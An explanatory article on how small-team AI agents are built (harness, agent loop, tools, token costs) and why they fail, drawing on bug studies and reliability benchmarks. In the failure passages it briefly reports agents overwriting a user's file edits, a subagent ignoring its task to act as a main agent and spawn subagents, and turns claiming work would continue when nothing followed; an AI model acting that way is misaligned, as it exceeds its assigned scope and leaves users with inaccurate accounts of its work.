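# AI agents built by small teams and independent developers: how they are put together and why they fail

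## What small-team agents are and how they came about

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and uses it to choose the next action, until the task is finished. Large companies build agents, but so do independent developers and small teams, who rent a model from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google and write the rest of the program themselves. The core of the code they write fits in about a dozen lines. Small teams have expanded this core into programs that edit software, answer customers, manage email and process documents overnight.

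### The parts, in one example

Take a small business that receives invoices by email and wants each one saved in the right supplier's folder.

A language model does the reading. It is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Training on a very large amount of text sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. The model processes text in tokens, which are often only part of a word, and its context window is the limit on how many tokens it can take in during one call. Most small teams rent the model through an API (application programming interface) rather than run it on their own machines. Their program sends text over the internet to the provider's computers and gets text back, and the provider charges by the token.

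The model only produces text, so it can't put a file in a folder by itself. The developer writes ordinary functions, such as `read_attachment`, `find_supplier` and `file_invoice`, and sends the model a description of each, along with some instructions and the new email. The model can then answer with a tool call, which is structured text that names one of the functions and its arguments, such as `file_invoice` with the supplier "Hartley Plumbing" and the amount 480. Nothing happens until the developer's code detects the tool call and runs the function. The code then adds the result to the text it sends the model next time. In *12 Factor Agents*, a guide for people who build such systems, Dex (2025) writes that the model decides what to do and ordinary code controls how it happens.

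Developers call this surrounding code the harness. It builds the model's input, runs the tool calls and determines when to stop. Processing one invoice might take four passes, or steps. The model's first reply contains a call to read the attachment, the second a call to look up the supplier, and the third a call to file the invoice. The fourth only reports that the job is done, and since it contains no tool call, the harness stops.

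The same job doesn't need an agent. The developer could write a workflow instead, with the steps fixed in advance: code extracts the text of the attachment, one call to the model picks out the supplier and the amount, and code saves the file. A workflow costs less, behaves more predictably, and would do just as well for most invoices. But if an invoice arrives without the supplier's name, the workflow can't handle it unless the developer planned for that case. The agent may search older emails for the same bank account number and find the supplier that way, but it may also pick the wrong supplier and file the invoice there.

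This distinction between agents and workflows follows Anthropic's December 2024 essay *Building effective agents*, and many people don't use it. The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog post of the same name recommending the essay, complained that most people who say "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. Dex found that most products sold as "AI agents" were largely ordinary code with a few model calls at well-chosen points. Many of those products are workflows by Anthropic's definition.

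A framework is a ready-made library that supplies much of the harness. The developer of the invoice agent might use one and write only a role, a goal and a list of tools, leaving the wording of the model's input to the library.

### From AutoGPT to personal agents

On March 30, 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, Toran Bruce Richards published a program called AutoGPT. Fortune (2023) described him as the Edinburgh-based founder of Significant Gravitas, a company that borrowed software techniques from video games. Three days later Yohei Nakajima published BabyAGI. In both programs the model in effect wrote its own prompts. The user typed a goal, the model broke it into tasks, and the program fed those tasks back to the model one at a time. BabyAGI also had the model add new tasks and reorder the list as results came in.

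BabyAGI and AutoGPT ran in an endless loop, calling APIs that anyone could already rent instead of training a model, as Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* explained that April. According to Fast Company Middle East, Nakajima had cut BabyAGI to 105 lines of code before uploading it so that other people could build on it. AutoGPT had about 7,300 lines and could copy code repositories, start further agents and send tweets.

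Richards's original demonstration was an AI that would develop and run businesses by itself, with the sole goal of increasing its user's net worth. By default AutoGPT waited for the user to approve each step, but it also had a "continuous" mode that skipped the approvals, which Latent Space judged "very likely to go wrong". Within about two weeks it was the top trending project on GitHub, the site where most open-source developers share their code.

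Frameworks spread in the same period. The best known, LangChain, predates AutoGPT. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) dates its release to October 2022, when developers used it mainly to connect models to collections of documents. Libraries meant for agents from the start came after AutoGPT. They include AutoGen, in which several agents converse; CrewAI, which gives each agent a role, as in a team; and LangGraph, which represents the possible steps as a graph.

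By late 2024 some experienced builders were advising against agent frameworks. Anthropic reported that, among the dozens of teams it had worked with, the most successful used simple patterns and no complex framework. It recommended starting with direct API calls, because a framework's extra layers can hide the model's inputs and outputs, making faults hard to trace. Dex, who had tried nearly all the frameworks, came to the same view in 2025 and found that most of the strong startup founders Dex talked to were writing their own code.

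It is less clear how far teams have turned away from frameworks. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams, from startups to global companies, and 17 had written their own harness. But 61% of the working systems in their wider survey used a framework. They suggest that teams drop frameworks as their systems mature, which is plausible, though only two of the teams described doing so.

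The personal agents of 2026 brought in users who could not program. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger began one of them, OpenClaw, as a weekend project in November 2025. It connects a model to its owner's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It went viral in late January 2026. Li and colleagues write that by March 3 it had more stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) than any other software project on the site.

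### Four kinds of system

Small teams build agents for all sorts of jobs, but four kinds come up again and again.

Coding agents read a project's files, change them and run the program to see whether the change worked. *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (Zechner, 2025) describes one such agent, pi. Zechner had mostly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but grew tired of it because its built-in instructions and tools changed with every release, which broke his way of working. So he wrote pi, a harness with four basic tools for reading, creating and editing files and running commands. It works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several other providers, and the user can switch between them mid-session. Coding suits agents unusually well because software tests quickly show whether the code works, and the agent can use the results to try again.

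A personal assistant such as OpenClaw works for one person and has access to that person's machine and accounts. It stays on, so its owner can send it a request from a phone and come back later for the result. Nobody can write a test suite for a request like "sort out my inbox", and a mistake may involve an email to a real person.

Unlike older support chatbots, customer-service agents can take actions. If a customer writes that a parcel never arrived, the agent can look up the order, issue a refund and update the support ticket. Anthropic names customer service and coding as the two most promising uses of agents it has seen, and notes that several companies charge their clients only for the cases their agent resolves. That pricing is some evidence that the agents work, since the seller loses money on failures, but how much it shows depends on who decides what counts as resolved.

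The invoice example belongs to the fourth kind, document pipelines that run in the background. One of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, anonymized as C01, runs a pipeline that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for a patient's treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each stage, but the order never changes. Speed hardly matters, because even several minutes per case is far quicker than the manual process. Feedback is a harder problem, because the team may learn of an error only when an approval comes late or someone loses money.

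### What small builders share with the labs, and what they lack

Small teams and independent developers can use the same frontier models (the most capable on the market) as everyone else, paying by the token. Zechner's pi can call the same Claude models that Claude Code uses. Of the 20 teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues, 17 used closed frontier models, whose weights the provider does not release. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

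The developer usually can't alter the model. If it keeps confusing the invoice date with the due date, the lab that made it could train the error away, but the developer has to reword the instructions, add a check in the harness or try another model. Some models do come with downloadable weights, and some providers let customers train a model further on their own examples. Most teams don't do this, and 14 of the 20 used models exactly as they came. Further training takes a lot of work, and a team may have to repeat it when the next version of the model arrives.

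People who rent a model also depend on the provider's prices. Until early April 2026, people could run OpenClaw on a flat-rate Claude subscription. Then Anthropic stopped covering such third-party tools, as The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reported, and their users had to buy extra usage or pay by the token. The company cited capacity, saying it had not designed its subscriptions for software that calls a model around the clock. Steinberger tried to talk Anthropic out of the change but only got it delayed by a week.

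The terms kept changing after that. In June, Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* announced that the company was pausing a separate change to how it bills for its own agent-building kit. It added that use through third-party apps "still" drew on subscription limits, which seems to conflict with the April rule. In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to some of its plans. Anyone who sells a product built on Claude has to follow these changes and work out how they affect costs.

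AI companies also retire their older models. OpenAI does so regularly and warns customers that their software may need updates to keep working. It removed GPT-4, the model behind the excitement of 2023, from its API on October 23, 2026. Anthropic promises in *Model deprecations* to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, after which any request to that model fails. Companies can shut down whole products as well. In June 2026, OpenAI announced on its *Deprecations* page that Agent Builder, a tool for making agents, would shut down on November 30.

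Even with notice, the details of a model shutdown can be confusing. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum titled *Clarification needed*, a developer asked about the coming shutdown of one dated version of GPT-5 mini. The developer wanted to know whether the undated name "gpt-5-mini" would still work afterwards, and which model it would then reach. The answer determines whether the developer's program keeps running and whether it behaves as it did before.

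Then there is staff. Large labs employ people to test models and to attack their own systems in search of weaknesses. A project with one developer has one developer. Even among the 20 interviewed teams, some of them at very large companies, 15 had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers and relied on user feedback and live monitoring. Security is no better covered. When OpenClaw opened to outside contributors in early 2026 it had no security response team, Li and colleagues report. Nor did it require any code review for the skills that strangers submitted to its marketplace. (A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent reads when a task calls for it.)

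### Capability and reliability

Capability is whether an agent can do a task at all, while reliability is whether it behaves correctly and consistently, even when small things change, and whether its failures are predictable and do limited harm.

Two invoice agents can each file 90 out of 100 invoices correctly but fail in different ways. One might always fail on the ten handwritten invoices and put them in a folder marked "unsure". The other might fail on a different ten each time and occasionally overwrite an older file. Both would score 90% on an ordinary test. The first agent's owner would only have to go through the handwritten invoices, but the second's would have to check all 100, which is about as much work as filing them by hand.

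Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same point about the average success rates that most benchmarks report. They tested 15 models released over about two years and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. Over that period, switching to a more capable model did little to make an agent dependable. The study predates the models of late 2026, so it doesn't measure how far they have closed the gap. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed mostly try to make agents reliable through the code around the model, by limiting the number of steps, restricting the tools and having a person approve risky actions.

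## The agent loop: how a model's text becomes an action

The core of the harness is the agent loop, which repeats the cycle of model call, action and result until the run ends.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose the invoice agent has read an attachment and now has to find the supplier. The harness first assembles the model's input. The input starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, such as "use the folder 'unsure' if no supplier matches". The tool descriptions follow, and then the history: the email, the model's earlier replies and the results of earlier tool calls. The harness sends all of this each time it calls the model, because the model retains nothing between calls.

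The harness parses the model's reply, separating any tool call from ordinary prose. If there is a call to `find_supplier`, the harness checks that this function exists and that the arguments have the right names and types. This check would catch an amount written as "four hundred and eighty" where the code needs a number, but it would miss a wrong supplier name, because that is still valid text.

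The harness then runs the function and appends the result to the history. Last, it tests the stop conditions. The usual one is a reply with no tool call. Many harnesses also stop at a maximum number of steps or a spending limit. In pseudocode:

```
history = [task]
steps, spent = 0, 0
while steps < MAX_STEPS and spent < MAX_SPEND:
    reply = call_model(SYSTEM_PROMPT, TOOL_DESCRIPTIONS, history)
    steps += 1
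    spent += cost(reply)
    if reply.is_empty or reply.is_cut_off:
        continue                       # ask again; this counts as a step
    history.append(reply)
    if not reply.tool_calls:
        return reply.text              # no action requested: finished
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        error = check_arguments(call)
        result = error or run_tool(call)
        history.append(shorten(result))
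return "Stopped at the limit, task unfinished"
```

The loop comes from ReAct ("reasoning and acting"), a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues presented in 2023. The model writes a thought and an action, then the program carries out the action and returns the result to the model as an "observation" before the next thought. Early frameworks implemented this in plain text: they prompted the model to write labels such as "Thought:" and "Action:" and then searched the reply for them.

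Parsing labels from the model's text was fragile. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a LangChain user who plugged in flan-t5-xl, a small open model. The model replied "Assistant, how can I help you today?", the parser found no labels, and the program crashed. The bug report drew 81 comments. Current model APIs return tool calls in a separate structured field, which removes most of this guesswork, but the cycle is the same.

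### pi, a loop with four tools

Zechner's coding agent pi shows how little a working harness needs beyond the loop. The version Zechner described in November 2025 had four tools: `read`, `write`, `edit` and `bash`. `edit` replaces one exact passage with another, and `bash` runs any command the user could type into a terminal, so the model can search files or run tests without a special tool for either. The system prompt contained a line on the model's role, a list of the tools, a few guidelines (such as "Be concise in your responses") and the location of pi's manual. Together with the full tool descriptions, it used less than 1,000 tokens.

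His main reason was to control the model's input. Other harnesses insert text that the user never sees, and in his experience a model writes better code when the developer decides exactly what goes in. In a later talk, *Building pi in a World of Slop*, Zechner (2026) gave the example of harnesses that report code errors to the model after every edit. Code is often broken halfway through a change, so the reports distract the model from finishing the change.

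He also saw no need for a 10,000-token prompt explaining the job, because labs train their models so heavily on coding-agent work. He left out a built-in to-do list because keeping it up to date would give the model another chance to make mistakes.

Zechner tested the design by running pi with Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with five attempts per task. The agent placed sixth on the leaderboard in late 2025. So a very small harness could compete at the time, but the ranking also reflects differences between models, because rivals such as OpenAI's Codex ran with their own. The benchmark team's own agent, Terminus 2, is better evidence that a small harness can compete. It only passes keystrokes to a terminal and returns what appears there, yet it often scored above more elaborate harnesses, including some that labs had built for the same family of models.

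Zechner also noticed during the run that error rates rose and scores fell once the US West Coast came online. He started a second run limited to European hours.

Pi has grown since then. In April 2026, Zechner announced in *I've sold out* (2026) that he was joining the company Earendil and taking pi with him. OpenClaw uses pi as its core. *Pi 1.0* (2026), Earendil's announcement of the October 1 release, reports that pi has hundreds of thousands of users a week. Pi still ships without subagents, but it now supports MCP, the common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Zechner had ruled out MCP support in 2025. Earendil's *You Said No MCP!* (2026) explains that the changes made to support it proved useful for other things too, including codemode, in which the model writes a short script that combines several tool calls.

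These additions make the prompt longer. According to the release notes in Earendil's *Pi 1.4.0*, a request with the default tools and codemode used about 5,300 tokens until version 1.0 cut it to 3,300. That is still more than three times the 2025 figure.

### What it costs to resend the history

Because the harness resends the history at every step, the cost of a run grows faster than its length. Take an agent whose first request has 5,000 tokens and whose history gains 2,000 tokens per step. Step 1 sends 5,000 tokens, step 2 sends 7,000 and step 50 sends 103,000. The total over *n* steps is

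5,000*n* + 1,000*n*(*n* − 1)

and the second term grows with the square of *n*. Fifty steps send 2.7 million input tokens. A hundred steps send 10.4 million, almost four times as many for twice the number of steps.

Earendil's *Pi 1.6.0* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The table uses the input price. Its last column shows the effect of prompt caching, assuming for illustration that text the provider has already processed costs a tenth of the normal price and that storing it is free.

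| Steps | Input tokens sent | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140,000 | $1.12 | $0.28 |
| 50 | 2,700,000 | $21.60 | $2.90 |
| 100 | 10,400,000 | $83.20 | $9.78 |

The model's output adds much less to the cost. If it accounted for 500 of the 2,000 tokens added at each step, 50 steps would produce 25,000 output tokens, which cost $1. A long system prompt is more expensive than it looks because it is sent with every request. An extra 9,000 tokens in the prompt would add 450,000 input tokens over 50 steps, or $3.60 without caching.

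Prompt caching works because each request in the loop is normally the previous one with something added at the end. The provider stores its processed version of the earlier text and charges less when the next request begins with exactly the same text. Caching doesn't change the number of tokens, so the cost still grows with the square of the run's length, but the price per cached token is much lower. Cached text still takes up the same amount of the context window.

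The match must be exact from the first token onward. If a developer puts the current time in the system prompt, every request differs near the top, and the provider has to process nearly everything again at full price. Adding a tool in the middle of a run can have the same effect, as can compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary.

Much of the recent work on pi concerns this problem. Since version 1.0.1, a user of Anthropic's models can redefine a tool mid-session without losing the cache. Caches also expire when an agent is idle, so pi now refreshes them for up to 30 minutes between runs, but only when it calculates that a refresh will save more than it costs. Earendil has also changed how pi works with Anthropic's models, so that pi sends only the new messages and Anthropic's server continues from the previous reply. If an earlier part of the conversation changes,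 pi sends the whole conversation again.

A short job can cost only a few dollars. Starry Hope's how-to guide *Pi Coding Agent Extensions on Omarchy* (2026) reports a bill of $4.35 for a session in which pi, using Claude Opus, wrote and tested a desktop add-on over three requests.

### How the loop breaks

Many faults in agents are ordinary programming faults. For *When Agents Fail* (2026), Islam, Ayon and colleagues reviewed 4,341 posts and code snippets from GitHub, the programmers' question site Stack Overflow and the forums of the AI platform Hugging Face, and kept the 1,268 that showed a bug in an agent. Two doctoral students independently labeled the type, cause and effect of each bug from Stack Overflow and GitHub.

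Logic errors, such as a missing condition, were the largest type, at 22.6% of the bugs on Stack Overflow and 30.2% on GitHub. Library problems (wrong versions, conflicting requirements) and configuration mistakes each accounted for 17 to 19%. Failures to parse the model's output made up only 3.6% on Stack Overflow and 0.5% on GitHub. The most common effect was a crash, at 60.6% on Stack Overflow and 47.0% on GitHub. Endless loops were below 1% on both sites.

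These figures describe people who were still building, because programmers go to Stack Overflow when their code won't run. More of the posts date from 2023 than from any other year, and the frameworks were new then.

Chen and colleagues looked at a narrower group of bugs, in projects that people already use. Their July 2026 study covers two coding agents (Codex and Google's Gemini CLI) and two frameworks (LangChain and CrewAI). They collected all 32,373 issues that users had opened on the projects' GitHub pages up to April 2026. They filtered these by keyword and required a minimum amount of discussion, which left 3,037 issues for two of the researchers to read by hand. They kept the 255 bugs that appear only when the model gives a particular kind of reply and the harness handles it badly.

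| What the user saw | Codex and Gemini CLI | LangChain and CrewAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result, no warning | 89 | 19 | 108 |
| Crash | 25 | 46 | 71 |
| Error message in place of a reply | 20 | 14 | 34 |
| Same action again and again | 29 | 4 | 33 |
| No response | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 172 | 83 | 255 |

The two researchers divided most of the reading, so one person's judgment often decided a label. The counts also reflect what users chose to report and discuss, which may differ from how often each failure happens. Still, the difference between the columns is large. Crashes make up 55% of the framework bugs, close to what Islam and colleagues found, but only 15% of the bugs in the two finished coding agents, where just over half of the reports concern wrong results that came without warning. This is possibly because a mature harness already catches the exceptions that would crash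 a new one, leaving the failures that raise no exception. After a developer stops an agent from crashing, some of its remaining failures will therefore probably be harder to notice.

What happens after a malformed tool call depends largely on the harness. In 62 of the reports, the model called a real tool with arguments that the harness couldn't handle. LangChain let the exception through and crashed in 11 of 12 cases. Gemini CLI often returned the error to the model for another try, and 13 of its 29 cases turned into retry loops. CrewAI displayed the raw error in 5 of 7 cases. In one of the CrewAI cases, the model left out the name of the "coworker" agent it was supposed to ask, and the user saw only `'NoneType' object has no attribute 'startswith'`.

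The harness sometimes corrupts a valid call. For example, Gemini CLI passed text containing backticks to the command line, which treated the words between the backticks as a command and deleted them from the text.

Models also return empty replies, which caused 12 of the bugs. Gemini CLI tended to receive one after loading many files at once. It then silently dropped the user's latest message and continued as if the model had finished. Replies can also be cut off when the model reaches its output limit. Pi's summaries of long sessions used to fail because long reasoning ran into a fixed output cap, which Earendil removed in version 1.4.0.

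In one of the 33 retry loops, Gemini CLI tried to replace a passage in a file, but the passage it specified didn't exactly match anything there. The tool reported zero matches, the model read the file again and made the same mistake, and this went on until the harness reached its step limit or the user closed the session. Pi's `edit` tool also requires an exact match, so the same thing could happen there. Every failed attempt uses tokens and stays in the history, where it can make the model's later replies worse.

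An agent can also stop too early. A reply without a tool call is only a rough sign that the work is finished. If the model writes "I'll file the invoice now" but doesn't include the call, a simple harness ends the run with the invoice unfiled. Codex users reported turns that ended with a message saying that work was continuing and results would follow, but nothing more happened. In another Codex case, automatic compaction produced a summary that omitted the files the agent had already edited. The agent made a new plan, as if it had just started, and waited for the user.

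Sometimes the loop never stops. One Codex subagent received a copy of the main agent's history along with its own task. It followed the history instead of the task, acted as a second main agent and tried to start subagents of its own. A run can also freeze mid-step. When a command in Codex ran past its time limit, the harness killed the main process, but a child process kept running and held the output channel open, so the harness kept waiting for the channel to close.

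### The usual guards and what they cost

A step limit is the simplest protection against a loop that doesn't end. If a typical invoice takes four steps, a limit of 15 leaves room for difficult ones. It also caps a runaway loop at 285,000 input tokens, which would cost $2.28 without caching in the example above. But the harness may also stop a long job that was going well and leave it half done.

Zechner's loop had no such limit in 2025. "I never found a use case for that," he wrote. That is reasonable for someone at the terminal who can interrupt the agent, but nobody is watching an invoice agent that runs overnight.

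A spending limit deals with the cost directly, but the harness has to track what it has spent. Zechner found that some providers report token counts only at the end of a reply, so the harness can't price a request it aborts. He considered pi's totals good enough for personal use but not for billing customers. The harness also can't determine the price of a call until after making it. At step 100 of the example, one more call costs $1.62 without caching, so a strict budget needs some margin.

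Retries suit temporary faults, such as an overloaded provider. Earendil's *Pi 0.66.0* (2026) extended automatic retries to requests that end before the provider has sent anything. Retrying does little for a persistent fault, and each attempt may mean paying for the whole input again. Retry limits can also multiply, so one step can lead to nine calls if the provider's software library makes up to three attempts and the harness runs that process up to three times. Retrying a tool is riskier than retrying the model, because the first attempt may already have sent an email or made a payment.

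The harness can break a loop of failing actions by counting identical calls and stopping after, for example, the third. This adds almost no overhead, but it misses a failing action that the model rewords each time. It may also block legitimate repetition, such as checking every minute whether a long job has finished.

Errors should go back to the model in a short form. If a 3,000-token error report enters the history at step 10 of a 50-step run, the harness sends it again with each of the next 40 requests, which adds 120,000 input tokens. Tool results should be short too. One CrewAI user asked for a single database record, the tool returned ten thousand, and the next request exceeded the model's context window and crashed the agent. However, when the harness shortens text, it may cut a line that the model needs.

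A short error message also has to help the model correct its mistake. The CrewAI message about `NoneType` was brief but didn't identify the missing argument. Pi now returns messages such as `path: missing` or `limit: expected number, got string`. When a model's script refers to `tools.Bash`, the error suggests `tools.bash`. Pi also repairs some mistakes itself, such as by converting a number that arrives as text. This saves a step but relies on a guess about the intended input.

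None of these guards detects a wrong result that arrives without a warning, the most common symptom in Chen and colleagues' study. To catch one, the harness has to check the outcome itself before marking the task as finished. The invoice agent's harness could confirm that the file exists in the supplier's folder and that the amount matches the attachment. The developer has to write such a check for each kind of task, and many tasks have no simple test.

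Even the developers of large projects often don't settle whether a bug should be fixed in the harness or the model. Of the 255 bugs, they fixed 62 with a change to the harness and attributed 39 to the model. In most of the others, they joined the discussion but didn't settle on either. One user reported that Codex had overwritten the user's changes to a file and suggested that the harness check the file's version before each edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". A small team can't change the model, so an imperfect version check may still be worth having.

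## How errors add up over a task, and how reliability is measured

An agent can make a mistake at any step without triggering an error message, and longer runs give it more chances to do so. Suppose each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single failed step ruins the task. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 50, that is about 0.61, so the agent would fail about 39% of such tasks.

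| Success per step | 4 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

To finish 90% of its 50-step tasks, an agent can make only one error in about 475 steps, and to finish 99%, only one in about 5,000.

Catching errors can make a task much more likely to succeed. If the agent or the harness repairs a share *r* of the errors, the failure rate per step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). Repairing 80% of errors lowers a 1% failure rate per step to 0.2%, and the 50-step task then succeeds about 90% of the time. A check in the harness can therefore help as much as a model that makes a fifth as many errors. But if the check also spoils one correct step in a thousand, success drops to 86%.

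### Where the simple model goes wrong

The formula's prediction depends on what the developer counts as a step. If pi's codemode turns 50 tool calls into ten scripts and *p* stays at 0.99, the predicted success rate rises from 61% to 90%, although the agent is doing the same work. In practice, a script with five calls can go wrong in more ways than a single call, so *p* would fall. A value of *p* therefore applies only to the harness and kind of task for which it was measured.

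The number of steps isn't fixed either. When Rabanser and colleagues gave agents the same task several times, they mostly chose the same kinds of action but in a different order, and the computing they used varied widely. Steps also differ in importance, since a wrong refund can make the whole task fail while a wasted search costs a few cents.

Errors aren't independent, and this can make the formula too pessimistic. Suppose an agent never errs on 90% of its jobs but gets one step in ten wrong on the other 10%. Its average accuracy is still 99% per step, yet it completes 90% of its 50-step jobs rather than the 61% the formula gives, because all the errors fall on the same few jobs.

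The formula can also be too optimistic, for instance when a developer adds a second agent as a backup. If two agents each fail 10% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both fail together only 1% of the time. If they fail on the same tasks, the backup doesn't help. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates would underestimate how often both fail.

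How often an agent recovers from its errors is the hardest part to estimate. Repairing 80% of errors seems plausible for code with good tests, since a failed test identifies the problem. In other work, the agent often has to notice the mistake itself, and it may still fail to fix it, as Gemini CLI's retry loops showed. Early mistakes can also make later steps wrong. If the invoice agent picks the wrong supplier at its second step, it will file the invoice in the wrong folder at its third, even if it does the third step correctly.

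Results on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, give some evidence about the effect of task length. The easiest questions take one or two steps and the hardest take six or more. Accuracy fell with difficulty for every model that Rabanser and colleagues tested, and the Gemini and Claude models took far more actions on the harder questions. This fits the idea that errors add up, but it doesn't confirm *p*ⁿ, because the longer questions also require harder reasoning. The researchers leave how errors compound over long sessions to future work.

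### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A developer can avoid the problem of defining a step by running whole tasks several times and counting the successes. Two measures summarize the counts. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. For a task with success rate *p*,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

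and the score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. pass@k suits a programmer who generates eight versions of a function and keeps one that passes the tests. pass^k suits an airline's support agent, which has to handle the same request correctly for every customer who makes it.

The average success rate determines neither measure. All three of these agents succeed 90% of the time overall:

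| Success rate by task | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every task | 43% | nearly 100% |
| 1.0 on half the tasks, 0.8 on the rest | 58% | nearly 100% |
| 1.0 on nine tasks in ten, 0 on the rest | 90% | 90% |

The agent in the last row behaves like the invoice agent that fails only on handwritten invoices. It has the lowest pass@8 of the three, because trying again never helps, but by far the highest pass^8.

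In practice the developer doesn't know *p* and has to estimate both measures from *c* successes in *n* runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard estimate for pass@k, and *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the one for pass^k:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. One formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which at least one run succeeded, and the other gives the share in which every run succeeded.

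These estimates are right on average but can be far off for a single task. *AgentWorld* calculates a pass^8 of 2.2% for an agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, and treats this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. With ten runs, the estimate is 2.2% for eight successes, 20% for nine and 100% for ten, so the result of one run can change it greatly. To measure pass^8 accurately, a developer needs many more runs, or many tasks to average over.

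*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran 500 tasks ten times each, criticizes related work for often reporting a success rate from a single run. Even a few repeats are useful for debugging. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether the agent solves them always, sometimes or never, then compares the number of successes per task before and after a change. This can show that a task went from one success to two, an improvement that pass^k would miss if the agent still fails sometimes.

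### How the Princeton study measured reliability

Repeated success is only part of reliability. Engineers traditionally define it as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, think this definition doesn't yet carry over to agents, because there is no agreement on what counts as a failure and no fixed range of requests. They looked at how fields such as aviation and nuclear power treat reliability and took four dimensions from them, with twelve metrics in all. The main scores run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best:

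| Dimension | Main score |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded |
| Robustness | Accuracy under a disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the agent's stated confidence and *y* is 1 for success, 0 for failure |
| Bounded harm | 1 minus the share of runs that break a rule times the average severity of those violations |

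The first formula, outcome consistency, gives a score of 1 to a task that the agent solves in all five runs or in none. A task with four successes scores 0.36, and one with three scores 0.04. The full consistency score also includes how similar the agent's actions and costs are from run to run. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers left harm out of this average because averaging could hide a rare disaster.

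The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA supplied 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files or running code, each with one short correct answer. People typically get more than 90% of them right.

The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service. A second program plays an airline customer who wants, for example, to change a flight, and the agent has to follow the airline's rules while it looks up records and changes bookings. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. The faulty tasks had a large effect on scores. Princeton's *Provider: Google* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.8% on all 50 tasks and 71.8% on the 26 verified ones.

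The protocol called for five runs of each task. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero where possible. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the provider's calculations, which can change with server load.

They then disturbed the agents in three ways. First, a fault injector interrupted each call with a probability of 0.2 to imitate timeouts and server errors. Second, they changed formats, so that `flight_number` became `flightNumber` and 14:00 became 2:00 PM. Third, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.

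After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o read the traces and marked any broken rules as low, medium or high severity.

### What the scores show

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results. These are the averages over both benchmarks for seven of the models, from oldest to newest:

| Model | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Rewording |
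|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.2% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

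Between the first row and the last, accuracy rises from 17% to 80% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.85. The gain in reliability looks small partly because the scale can give a weak agent a high consistency score for failing the same way every time. Claude 3 Haiku does this on τ-bench, with an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76 in Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

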